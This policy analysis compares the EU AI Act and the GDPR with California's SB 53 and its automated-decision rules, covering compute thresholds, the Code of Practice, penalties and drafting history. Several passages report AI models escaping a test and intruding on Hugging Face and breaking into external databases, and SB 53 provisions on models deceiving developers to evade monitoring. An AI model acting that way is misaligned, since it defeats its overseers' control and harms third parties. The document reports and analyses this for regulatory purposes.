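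Ball and Ramakrishnan criticised a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP in a failed Californian bill, and they thought o1-mini almost certainly fell below it. It is harder to tell from outside OpenAI whether the model also fell below the EU's threshold. The objection applies to both thresholds, because two models with the same training compute can differ greatly in capability. Dozens of small models working together may also be more dangerous than one large model, even if each stays under the threshold.

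After the main training run, developers refine a model with further methods such as reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good answers. Ball and Ramakrishnan report estimates that this stage takes 10% to 20% of the total compute, and many observers expected the share to rise. The EU counts this compute, as well as the compute a developer uses to generate private training data, including data it discards. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps 10, all 100 count. But counting operations doesn't measure how much later training improves a model, and a little reinforcement learning can add a lot of ability.

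In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, and the guidelines exclude the compute used to train the large model. They also exclude research experiments that improve a model "only through lessons learnt by humans". But Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that developers are trying to automate much of their research, and if an AI system runs the experiments and applies the lessons itself, it is unclear whether the exclusion still applies.

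The European Commission concedes that compute is an imperfect proxy, but argues that developers can calculate it fairly easily, and before the model exists. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk if its capabilities or impact match those of models above it. Ball and Ramakrishnan themselves give another argument for a compute threshold, which developers can't avoid by testing less. If the law applied only to models with proven dangerous abilities, developers would have a reason not to look for those abilities.

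### Companies that modify a model

The medical software firm will probably fine-tune the model, or train it a little further on medical text. The guidelines treat a firm as the provider of a modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. They again use compute as the indicator, and the modification has to use more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

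For the model with 70 billion parameters, a third of the training compute is 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the firm fine-tunes the whole model on a billion tokens of medical text, the same formula gives 4.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The firm would have to use 5,000 times as much compute to become the model's provider. The European Commission accepts that few modifications currently come near the threshold and describes the rule as forward-looking. In The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, a Commission spokesperson explains that businesses making small changes should not bear all of a provider's obligations.

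A firm that does cross the line has to document only its own changes, unless the original model posed a systemic risk, in which case the firm takes on the full duties for such models. If a firm doesn't know the original compute and can't estimate it, the guidelines use a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. For a systemic-risk model, that is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A third of the 405-billion-parameter model's compute would be nearly four times as much, so a developer that keeps its figures secret can cause a lower threshold to apply to its customers.

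The rule's weakness is that small changes can greatly affect safety. Qi and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, removed many of the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on 10 harmful examples for less than $0.20. Under the guidelines, whoever does this is far from becoming a provider. The original developer remains responsible for the model, and the Commission's reasoning implies that the developer should foresee such tampering, because only very large modifications excuse it. A developer can screen for harmful examples when others fine-tune the model on its servers, but not when they fine-tune weights it has published.

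### The duties in Articles 53 and 55

The European Commission's *Article 53* page sets out the duties of all providers of general-purpose models. The European Union's *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* (2024) adds further duties for providers of models with systemic risk.

| Article | Duty | Who can use the result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 53 | Document how the company trained and tested the model | The AI Office, on request |
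| 53 | Explain the model's capabilities and limits | Companies that build on the model |
| 53 | Adopt a policy for complying with copyright law | Authors and publishers |
| 53 | Publish a summary of the training content | Anyone |
| 55 | Evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave | The developer and the AI Office |
| 55 | Assess and reduce systemic risks | The developer and the AI Office |
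| 55 | Track and report serious incidents | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| 55 | Protect the model and its physical infrastructure from attack | The developer |

These duties partly reconnect the sector regulators with the training decisions. According to the European Commission, a national authority that needs information about a model for its supervisory work can ask the AI Office to request it. The medical software firm can also complain to the AI Office if the developer breaks the rules. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can enforce these duties with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

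The developer would not have to fix the model's overconfidence. Article 53 requires it to explain the model's limits but sets no standard for how good the model has to be, so a developer could comply by telling its customers that the model often guesses. Article 55 requires developers to reduce only systemic risks, and the model with 70 billion parameters is under the threshold anyway. The bank, the software firm and the supplier of the marking program would have to design around the flaw.

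They may also have to do so with less information. A developer that releases its model under a free and open licence, and publishes the weights and certain other details, doesn't have to write either set of documentation unless the model poses a systemic risk. According to the guidelines, this is because such models are already open to inspection. But a software firm can't learn what the developer rewarded in training by downloading the model's weights.

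### The Code of Practice

Article 55 is short, and developers need more detail than it gives them. The Code of Practice of July 2025, which also sets the deadlines for incident reports, supplies much of it. The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The last of these, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists four risks that these providers must always assess:

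- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, for example a model that helps someone make a weapon;
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct or stop a model;
- cyber offence, such as the attack on Hugging Face;
- harmful manipulation, where a model influences people's beliefs or behaviour on a large scale.

Providers also have to look for other systemic risks, including risks to public health and fundamental rights. They estimate how likely and how severe each harm would be and decide whether the risk is acceptable. If it isn't, they reduce it and reassess until every risk is acceptable. The Code also partly makes up for a weakness of the compute threshold, because signatories consider the software around a model and the computing power available when people use it, as far as they can foresee them.

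The method resembles the GDPR's impact assessment in that the company first judges its own risks, and a regulator may later disagree. But a data protection impact assessment starts with the people whose data a company plans to process, while all four risks named in the Code can arise without personal data.

As of September 2026, the European Commission listed 21 signatories of the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta had refused to sign. TechInformed noted soon after publication that the list included no Chinese companies, although China makes many of the best models that anyone can download.

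A company that refuses to sign the code of practice must still show the Commission that it complies with the Act in some other adequate way. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. But signing gives weaker legal protection than following a harmonised standard would. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026, notes that the Commission had not yet requested standards for general-purpose models.

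### Regulating the use, the model or the company

The AI Act combines rules for uses with rules for models. Some critics would rely mainly on sector regulators, while Ball and Ramakrishnan would mainly regulate the companies that develop the models.

Advocates of regulating the uses of AI argue that harm depends on context. A confident mistake that would lose a pupil a few marks in an essay could kill a patient if made in a diagnosis. A banking supervisor knows what bad lending looks like and can act whether the error came from a language model, a spreadsheet or an employee. Existing regulators also have staff, inspection powers and years of past decisions to guide them. Advocates add that rules on use leave developers free to experiment. The British government chose this approach in *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), which asked existing regulators to apply five common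 principles in their own fields. A year later the government acknowledged that general-purpose systems did not fit neatly within any one regulator's remit.

Ball and Ramakrishnan make two objections to regulating uses. First, some of the most worrying risks arise in training. If a model has learned to deceive people, a bank that uses it can hardly detect this, let alone correct it. Second, regulating uses is costly. A Texas bill, HB 1709, would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that affects decisions on jobs, loans and much else. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a small business might have needed this paperwork to post a job advertisement on social media, because an algorithm chooses who sees the post.

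I would separate these objections: the point about training is strong, while the Texas example is weaker evidence against sector regulators.

HB 1709, like the AI Act, was a single law for many sectors. By contrast, a banking supervisor that adds a page on language models to its existing guidance wouldn't burden a shop hiring staff.

Regulating the model puts the duty on the company that can fix the fault, and one correction in training helps the bank, the hospital and the school at once. Besides the trouble with compute, Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a new model is hard to define because developers constantly fine-tune, combine and update their models. A rule requiring new disclosures after every small change would be unworkable, but a looser rule might miss an important change. The EU avoids much of this problem for a single developer's updates by treating them as part of the same model's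 life, with continuous duties.

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating the company. As an illustration, they suggest a law for any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of general AI models. They think AI developers are more like banks than drug makers. Regulators approve medicines one at a time because a pill doesn't change after it leaves the factory, but they supervise banks as institutions because financial products change quickly and a failure inside a bank can suddenly make a safe product risky.

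| Target | What brings the law into play | Main strength | Main gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Use | A loan decision or a diagnosis | Regulators know the field | Decisions made in training |
| Model | Training compute | Corrects a fault once for all customers | Abilities that don't depend on training compute |
| Company | Annual spending on AI research | Covers security, staff and internal tests | Dangerous models from smaller companies |

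Some dangers arise in the company as a whole rather than in any one model. A foreign government might steal a valuable training method, an employee might sabotage a safety system, or a company might quietly abolish the committee that was supposed to stop a risky release. A law aimed at the company could cover all of these. It could also cover the test that led to the Hugging Face intrusion, without any argument about whether OpenAI had placed the prototype on the market. It could require reports at regular intervals and before any major decision that might add dangerous capabilities, instead of having to define what counts as a new model.

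A model's compute triggers the EU's rules, but some of the resulting duties already concern how the company runs itself. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that signatories must assign four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. They must also give the people in these roles enough money, staff, information and computing power. Ball and Ramakrishnan regard this mixture of a model-based trigger and company-level duties as a sensible intermediate step, and California's 2025 law on frontier models adopted another version of it.

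Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that regulators could catch a company that divided its research among subsidiaries to evade a spending threshold, because courts and regulators are familiar with this tactic from banking and labour law and it would be easy to spot among the five to ten American firms at the frontier. They consider it a more serious objection that dangerous abilities may spread to companies that spend far less. Their proposal would still cover the firms with the most capable models, but they admit that they have no very good answer for the rest. They recommend heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure, which would help regardless of whose model was used in an attack.

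## California in 2025: one rule for automated decisions and another for catastrophic risk

California adopted its own combination of a compute threshold and company-level duties in Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025. A week earlier, the state had approved rules on automated decisions that its privacy agency wrote under the state's privacy act. Because the same government finished both at nearly the same time, most of the differences between them probably come from the harms they address rather than from legal tradition or the state of the technology.

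### The rules side by side

The automated-decision rules implement the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA), which gives residents rights over the information businesses hold about them. The rules cover technology that processes personal information and replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making, as the law firm Lowenstein explains. The decision must also be significant, meaning it gives or denies someone a loan, housing, education, work or health care. Human review exempts a tool only if the reviewer understands its output, considers other relevant information and has the authority to change the result.

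The agency removed references to artificial intelligence from these rules during drafting, according to Foley's *California Privacy Protection Agency Approves Draft Regulations*. The rules now treat a language model and a ten-line scoring formula the same way if they make the same decision about the same person.

Suppose a lender's software rejects loan applicants without involving a loan officer. From January 2027, the lender must tell applicants beforehand that it uses the software, let them opt out, and explain on request how the software reached its decision. It can refuse opt-outs if it offers an appeal to an employee who can overturn the decision. It must also write a risk analysis before it uses personal information in a new high-risk way, as Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits* describes.

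The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) applies based on computing power, whether or not a developer used personal data. It covers "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. That is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The heaviest duties fall on large frontier developers, defined as those whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, was above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

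| | Automated-decision rules | SB 53 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trigger | Software processes personal information and replaces a human in a significant decision | Somebody trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations |
| Who must comply | Businesses under the CCPA, including those with revenue above about $26.6 million | Frontier developers, with most duties only for those above $500 million in revenue |
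| Who benefits | The California resident whom the decision concerns | Anyone a catastrophe could hurt, and employees who report a danger |
| Before harm | Risk assessment, notice, chance to opt out | Published safety framework, report on each new model, regular summaries of risks from internal use |
| After harm | Explanation on request, sometimes a human appeal | Incident report to the state within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
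| Enforcer | The privacy agency and the Attorney General | The Attorney General |
| Top penalty | $2,663 per violation, or $7,988 if it is intentional or involves a child | $1 million per violation |

SB 53's penalty per violation is far larger, but privacy penalties can grow with the number of people affected. If the agency counted each ignored opt-out as a separate violation, a lender that ignored 376 opt-outs would face more than $1 million in penalties. A developer that fails to report an incident may have committed only one violation, however many people the incident hurt.

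The penalty clause also has a gap. The statute, reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires all frontier developers to report incidents, but its $1 million penalty applies only to large developers. A developer with $400 million in revenue that did not report an incident would break the law without facing this penalty.

### What SB 53 counts as a catastrophe

The framework that a large developer publishes must cover ten subjects, including how the company decides that a model's capabilities have become dangerous, what it does then, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects unreleased weights from theft. The framework must also address risks from models that the company uses only internally. The statute doesn't specify what the company should decide on any of these subjects. According to a California Legislature analysis, the bill simply requires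 developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks.

Under SB 53, a large developer has to comply with its own framework, and the Attorney General can seek a penalty if it doesn't. This makes the company's promises legally binding. But a vague promise is harder to break than a precise one, so a cautious lawyer might advise the company to promise less. Fortune (2026) reported that in February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety commitments when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied.

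A catastrophic risk, under SB 53, is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to one of two outcomes:

- death or serious injury of more than 50 people;
- more than $1 billion in damage to property.

The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model gave expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaped the control of its developer or user, or acted without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or to a crime such as murder or theft. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as damage. Harm from information doesn't count either if people could have found the information in much the same form from a source other than an AI model of this kind.

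Under these conditions, SB 53 would not cover a model that gave bad medical advice to thousands of people, a few of whom died each month, because the deaths would not come from a single incident. It also would not cover the hiring filter that rejects applicants from one ethnic group, however many people it rejected. California left such harms to its privacy rules, discrimination law and ordinary lawsuits.

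The duty to report is narrower still, because most reportable incidents involve harm that has already happened. One category covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. Others cover theft of a model's weights, tampering with them, and loss of control of a model, but only if these cause death or bodily injury. The remaining category requires no injury and covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

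The intrusion at Hugging Face tested these definitions within seven months of the law taking effect. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state concluded the intrusion did not meet the reporting threshold. Nobody was injured, so only the category on deception could have applied, and it is debatable whether models that escaped a test had deceived anyone. A developer can therefore lose control of a powerful model without having to report it to the state.

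In August 2026 OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53, asked California to extend the law to models in training and evaluation. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wanted developers to monitor these models for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. Such a rule would have covered the intrusion. It would also suit OpenAI commercially, because smaller competitors may struggle to pay for the monitoring, according to an executive quoted in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). OpenAI may have been motivated by both safety and commercial advantage, but the gap in the law exists in either case.

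### Why individual rights don't work for a shared risk

The loan applicant can make practical use of the rights in the privacy rules. An applicant who opts out gets a decision from a person, without affecting other applicants. An explanation may show that the software had the wrong income on file, which the applicant can have corrected under the CCPA.

Rights to opt out, consent and correct data don't protect people from a model that could help somebody engineer a virus. A Californian who has never used the model is as exposed to the virus as a customer is. Opting out would keep that person's data from the developer but wouldn't reduce the risk. Anyone who consents to the risk also accepts it for other people, and if the developer needed everybody's consent, one person could stop the model. A right to correction covers false records about a person, so it doesn't apply to the model's information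 about viruses, which isn't about any person and is dangerous because it is accurate.

Economists call this kind of safety a public good because a developer can't provide it to one resident and withhold it from another. Someone has to choose a level of risk for everyone, and that is normally the job of a legislature or a regulator.

Individuals can still have a useful role. The American Clean Air Act lets citizens sue a factory that exceeds its emission limits, even though everyone nearby breathes the same air. These citizens enforce a limit the government has already set, rather than choosing how much smoke to accept. SB 53 contains few such limits, and only the Attorney General can sue for its penalties, though members of the public can report incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

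SB 53 does give some rights to individuals, but mainly to the employees whose job is to manage the risk. A developer may not punish them for telling the Attorney General or federal authorities that its work poses a specific and substantial danger to the public. Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports and send the employee who made a report monthly updates on their response. Privacy law usually gives rights to the people at risk, and it seems sensible that SB 53 instead gives them to people who know about the risk.

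The legal scholar Daniel Solove argues that individual control already fails within privacy law. In *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma* (2013), he notes that people rarely read privacy notices and often misunderstand them when they do. Even a patient and well-informed person couldn't keep up, because too many organisations hold data about each of us. Harm also often comes from combining data. Someone may give a shopping history to one company and a location to another without foreseeing that a third will put them together and infer an illness. Solove does not argue for abolishing consent, because deciding for people what they may do with their data would take away their freedom to choose.

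The applicant facing the lender's software has some of these problems. The notice may be one of dozens that week, and someone who needs a loan quickly may not dare to ask for a slower process. Better design can partly help. California already makes businesses honour a browser setting that tells every website not to sell the user's data, so the user has fewer separate choices to make. No setting could let people opt out of the virus, so the failure there is more basic than the one Solove describes.

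Solove's argument also counts against treating privacy law as only a set of individual rights. The Californian package includes duties that apply whether or not anyone objects. According to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025), businesses that use personal information in risky ways must assess the risks and send the agency a summary by April 2028. The package also requires certain businesses to complete annual cybersecurity audits, which Manatt describes as independent.

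The privacy rules are stricter about independent checks than SB 53, the law on catastrophic risk. An early version of SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030, but lawmakers dropped them to satisfy opponents, according to an analysis for a committee of the California Assembly. A mid-sized retailer may therefore need an outside auditor for its customer database, while the developer of a model that could help build a weapon does not need one for its safety framework. Those who find the privacy precedent useful could fairly say that SB 53 would be better if it had borrowed more from the privacy rules, which were finished a week earlier.

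### Harm larger than the firm can pay for

Fines and lawsuits are supposed to make companies careful before anything goes wrong. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell explained when this fails. A firm that expects to pay for all the harm it causes has a reason to take every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents. But a firm can't pay more than it owns, so when the possible harm exceeds that amount, the firm doesn't expect to pay for the excess and takes too little care.

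A legal cap on fines has the same effect at a lower level. Suppose a developer with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion has a model that could cause €100 billion of harm. The highest fine would be €0.8 billion under the GDPR (4% of turnover) and €0.6 billion under the AI Act's rules for developers of general-purpose models (3%).

Suppose a precaution would lower the chance of the disaster by one percentage point. It is worth 1% of €100 billion to society, so the developer ought to take it if it costs less than €1 billion. A developer that considers only its own payments would value the precaution at 1% of what it expects to pay if the disaster happens.

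| What the developer expects to pay after the disaster | Amount | Most it would spend on the precaution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Top AI Act fine for model developers | €0.6 billion | €6 million |
| Top GDPR fine | €0.8 billion | €8 million |
| A whole year's turnover | €20 billion | €200 million |
| All of the harm | €100 billion | €1 billion |

If the precaution cost €50 million, it would be well worth it for society, but neither fine would be enough to persuade the developer to take it. Even this comparison overstates how well both laws deter, because it assumes that the regulator always imposes the maximum fine and that the disaster involves a breach of the law, which under the GDPR it often wouldn't.

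A fine capped at a percentage of turnover can be trivial compared with some harms, but the cap matters much less for the harms the GDPR usually deals with. The bug in ChatGPT may have exposed the data of 440 people in Italy, and a fine of €0.8 billion would be many times any plausible estimate of what they lost.

The arithmetic leaves out other deterrents. A developer whose model caused a disaster would lose customers and perhaps its licence to operate in some countries, and its managers might go to prison. Victims could also sue, whatever the maximum fine. These threats probably deter developers more than the fine does, but, as with the fine, the owners can't lose more than the company is worth.

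Shavell's remedy is to require the precaution in advance. The fine for skipping it then has to exceed what the developer saves, not match the harm from the disaster. Under the AI Act, a developer that skipped a €50 million test would risk a €600 million fine, so it should run the test if the AI Office would catch the omission more than one time in twelve. A low maximum fine is therefore not a decisive objection to the AI Act. The harder problems are specifying the right test and noticing when a developer has skipped it.

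SB 53 does badly on this measure and is a much weaker financial deterrent to catastrophe than the European fines. It requires no particular test, so a developer can be penalized for skipping one only if it promised that test in its own framework. Even then, a developer that skipped a $50 million test would save money by paying the penalty of $1 million per violation, unless a court found at least 50 violations.

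### Disclosure instead of deterrence

Supporters of SB 53 would answer that it was never meant to deter through penalties. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the law, describes SB 53 as a response to a dilemma about evidence. If lawmakers act too early, they may lock in rules that don't work, but if they wait, society stays exposed. SB 53 lets developers design their own safety practices, requires them to disclose the evidence behind those practices, and gives the government some means of checking. Lawmakers can then use what they learn to write stricter rules.

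This fits another part of Shavell's analysis. He thought that liability has an advantage over regulation when a firm understands its own risks better than the regulator does, as AI developers surely do. For catastrophic AI risk, the harm is too large for liability to work well, yet the regulator knows too little to prescribe the precautions. Disclosure is a reasonable way to start addressing the regulator's lack of knowledge, but it doesn't make liability work better for such large harms.

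It also depends on the disclosures being true. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard (ARI, 2025)*, by an American advocacy group, objects that the state will have to rely on media reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's suspicions to discover violations. The law forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk unless made reasonably and in good faith. But an official who reads only what the developer wrote will struggle to recognise a false statement, which is why losing the audits mattered.

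Other critics think lawmakers should give catastrophes less attention. When thousands of people called for a pause in AI development in 2023, the researchers Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell replied that hypothetical risks were distracting from harms already under way, such as the exploitation of workers and the spread of synthetic media. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that estimates of the probability of human extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy because there is no record of similar events to base them on.

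This objection applies to the table above, where both the 1% and the €100 billion are invented. Nobody can measure how much a given precaution lowers the chance of an engineered pandemic, so nobody can show that it is worth €50 million. A regulator can, however, count the lender's unfair rejections.

The objection is now weaker for some risks than for others. Ziosi and colleagues point out that models have found and exploited unknown software vulnerabilities and have broken into external databases, so autonomous cyberattacks are no longer hypothetical. These incidents are still far from causing 50 deaths. It also isn't clear that attention to one kind of harm reduces attention to the other. California finished both rules in the same month and put different agencies in charge of them, although the Attorney General has to find staff to enforce both.

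### Both rules in December 2026

The privacy rules took effect on 1 January 2026, but the duties on automated decisions start on 1 January 2027. Californians cannot yet use the new opt-out, so its practical value is unknown.

SB 53 also took effect in January 2026, and state politicians are already trying to go beyond it. In September, Newsom signed two laws on outside checks and then issued *Executive Order N-9-26* (Governor of California, 2026), which cited incidents of AI agents defeating security protocols. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) reports that one law creates state-approved organisations that can verify a model's safety, and the other creates a compulsory register of AI auditors from 2029. Neither requires a developer to submit to an audit. Volunteering for verification can help a developer in court, because a judge may treat it as relevant to liability,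 though not as conclusive.

The order led to recommendations in November. Under them, the state would set baseline safety standards itself and require developers to undergo independent testing during training as well as after release, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). It could also order an emergency shutdown of a model and limit the use of AI to design its own successors. These measures are still proposals, but they are much closer than the existing law to what Shavell's argument calls for, because they apply before the harm. Wolffe (2026) reported in *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI safety rules* that at the start of December Newsom was planning another order to prepare state agencies for new safety laws.

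Newsom had vetoed a stronger bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have required safety tests, annual outside audits and the ability to shut a model down promptly. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, now says that Newsom should have signed it. Audits and a shutdown plan might have exposed OpenAI's weak containment before July 2026, but an auditor could have missed it too.

The state is also using older law. On 16 November Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the intrusion, calling the company a public nuisance and its promises about safety deceptive. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta wants a court to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices he considers risky. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. A public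 nuisance claim has no threshold of 50 people or $1 billion, and a court order could change how OpenAI tests its models, whereas a $1 million penalty probably wouldn't.

New York and Illinois have adopted frameworks similar to SB 53, but in December 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Moses lists California's among its targets. The task force can argue that a state law burdens trade between states or conflicts with federal law, but a judge has to agree. SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law overrides it, and if a court strikes down one part, the rest stays in force. The task force is probably less likely to challenge the automated-decision rules, because they belong to a general privacy act and don't mention AI.

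By 4 December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI, but none had become law, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) from the news site Transformer. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up model evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, so California could keep any part of SB 53 that went further than the federal rules.

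## From the 2021 draft to ChatGPT: writing law for a technology that changes within a year

As with SB 53, a case soon arose that the AI Act's drafters had not planned for, and it arose before they had finished writing the law. OpenAI released ChatGPT nineteen months after the European Commission published its draft. The GDPR's drafters had an easier task because they were revising an old law.

### Two drafting histories

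In 1980 the OECD adopted privacy guidelines with eight principles. One was that organisations should specify their purpose for collecting personal data by the time they collected it, and keep later uses compatible with that purpose. The EU's Data Protection Directive of 1995 turned most of these principles into duties that member states had to write into national law. The GDPR kept them, and its rule on compatible purposes closely follows the 1980 text. The Commission's proposal for the GDPR, published in January 2012, mainly changed how the principles would work in practice, by replacing diverging national laws with one regulation and adding fines large enough to matter to a multinational company and a general duty to report breaches.

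Those negotiations also faced an outside shock when Edward Snowden, a former US intelligence contractor, revealed in June 2013 how US agencies obtained data from internet companies. The European Parliament responded with a clause that became Article 48, which limits when companies may hand personal data to foreign courts and authorities. The clause was a small addition because the draft already had a chapter on sending personal data abroad.

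The AI Act's drafters had no earlier AI law to revise. They borrowed the method of product safety law and sorted systems by intended purpose. In *Behind EU lawmakers' challenge to rein in ChatGPT and generative AI*, an April 2023 Reuters report, Coulter and Mukherjee found that the 108-page proposal used the word "chatbot" only once. Its references to generated content mostly concerned deepfakes.

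| Step | GDPR | AI Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Commission's proposal | January 2012 | April 2021 |
| Council's position | June 2015 | December 2022 |
| Parliament's position | March 2014 | June 2023 |
| Adoption | April 2016 | June 2024 |
| Main duties start | May 2018 | August 2025 for general-purpose models; December 2027 for listed high-risk uses |
| Time from proposal to adoption | 4 years 3 months | 3 years 2 months |

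Lawmakers adopted the AI Act about a year faster than the GDPR. But they have postponed the high-risk rules, the core of the original proposal, so these will start to apply more than six and a half years after they were proposed, compared with six years and four months for the GDPR.

### Before and after ChatGPT

Gabriele Mazzini, the principal author of the Commission's draft, blames ChatGPT's timing for much of what went wrong. Silicon Continent recounts a September 2025 interview with the *Neue Zürcher Zeitung* in which he described "enormous time pressure" and "apocalyptic scenarios". On this account, lawmakers should have started a separate, more careful process, but instead they attached a section on general-purpose models to a nearly finished text and left the old risk categories unchanged. The Commission's and Parliament's terms were to end in 2024, and everyone wanted to show voters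 a law. Mazzini now wants the EU to stop the Act or change it substantially. He doubts that the EU should regulate AI technology at all, and would rather have closed specific gaps in existing law.

An anonymous reader objected in a comment below the article that ChatGPT was not the only factor. The comment gives no details, but the Council's drafts support it. In November 2021 the Slovenian government, which was chairing the Council, proposed excluding general-purpose systems from the Act unless somebody used them in a high-risk application, according to Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021). Six months later the French government reversed this. Open Future's *French presidency proposal to include GPAI in scope* (2022) describes new articles that put some duties on makers of general-purpose systems that others might use for high-risk purposes. The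 Council adopted its position on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT's release, and the Council of the EU's *General Approach on AI Act* confirms that it included provisions on such systems.

ChatGPT therefore helps explain the form of the EU's final rules on general-purpose AI, but not why the EU decided to regulate it. Both Council texts still made duties depend on a possible high-risk use, whereas the adopted Act puts duties on a model's developer regardless of how the model is used.

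Parliament changed its mind faster than the Council had. In February 2023 Dragoș Tudorache, who co-led its work on the Act with Brando Benifei, told Reuters that generative AI was "not going to be covered" in depth. Wolff and colleagues note that the same month the two reportedly suggested adding systems such as ChatGPT to the high-risk list, but Parliament didn't adopt the idea. On 17 April they proposed that developers disclose the copyrighted material in their training data, and a small group of members agreed on a new draft within 11 days. The group rejected a stricter proposal to make developers ask rights holders for permission. Tudorache said he was "positively surprised" by how easily the members agreed.

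The national governments were harder to persuade. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy argued that regulating models contradicted the logic of a law about uses, and pushed for self-regulation. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) reports that negotiators settled the question on 8 December after a 36-hour session. The vocabulary changed too. Parliament's June 2023 text defined "foundation model", then a common term for a large model that others adapt, but the final Act dropped it.

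Lawmakers wrote the rules for general-purpose models in a hurry, as Mazzini says, but time pressure explains less than he suggests. *Silicon Continent* itself points out that the high-risk categories predate ChatGPT. The reliance on intended purpose does too, and Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius criticised it in 2021 with GPT-3 in mind. The general-purpose rules have also kept to their timetable, while lawmakers had to postpone the high-risk rules, which they had spent three years considering. This is partly because developers of general-purpose models could follow a Code of Practice that took less than a year to write, whereas the high-risk rules depend on standards that are late.

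### How fast the technology moved

The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. Just over a year later, Anthropic reported 41.3% for its new model in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). The AI Act's rules for listed high-risk uses start in December 2027, just over a year after that.

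Progress looks steadier on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The research group Epoch AI found in September 2026 that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November, Anthropic's new model raised the record from 169 to 174. The AI Omnibus took eight months from proposal to entry into force, which is fast for an EU law. At the rate Epoch found, the best score rises by nine or ten points in that time, about twice November's increase.

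Neither index measures danger, and rapid progress doesn't make every rule obsolete. A duty to check an employer's software for discrimination makes sense whether the software is a simple formula or an advanced agent. Rules that name a technique, a number or a list of uses become outdated faster. For example, the high-risk list covers software that selects or manages workers, but not an agent that does a freelancer's work. Whether it should cover such agents is debatable, but the drafters had little reason to consider the question in 2021.

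### What the Commission can change without a new law

The AI Act gives the Commission several ways to keep the law current. The strongest is the delegated act, a binding measure that the Commission adopts under a power the law grants it. Parliament and the Council normally have three months to block one, and can extend this to six.

| Part of the Act | Who can change it | How |
| --- | --- | --- |
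| Uses on the high-risk list | Commission | Delegated act, within the eight existing areas |
| Compute threshold for systemic risk | Commission | Delegated act |
| Guidelines on what the Act's terms mean | Commission | New guidelines, which don't bind courts |
| Code of Practice | AI Office, with developers and outside experts | New version, which developers may decline to sign |
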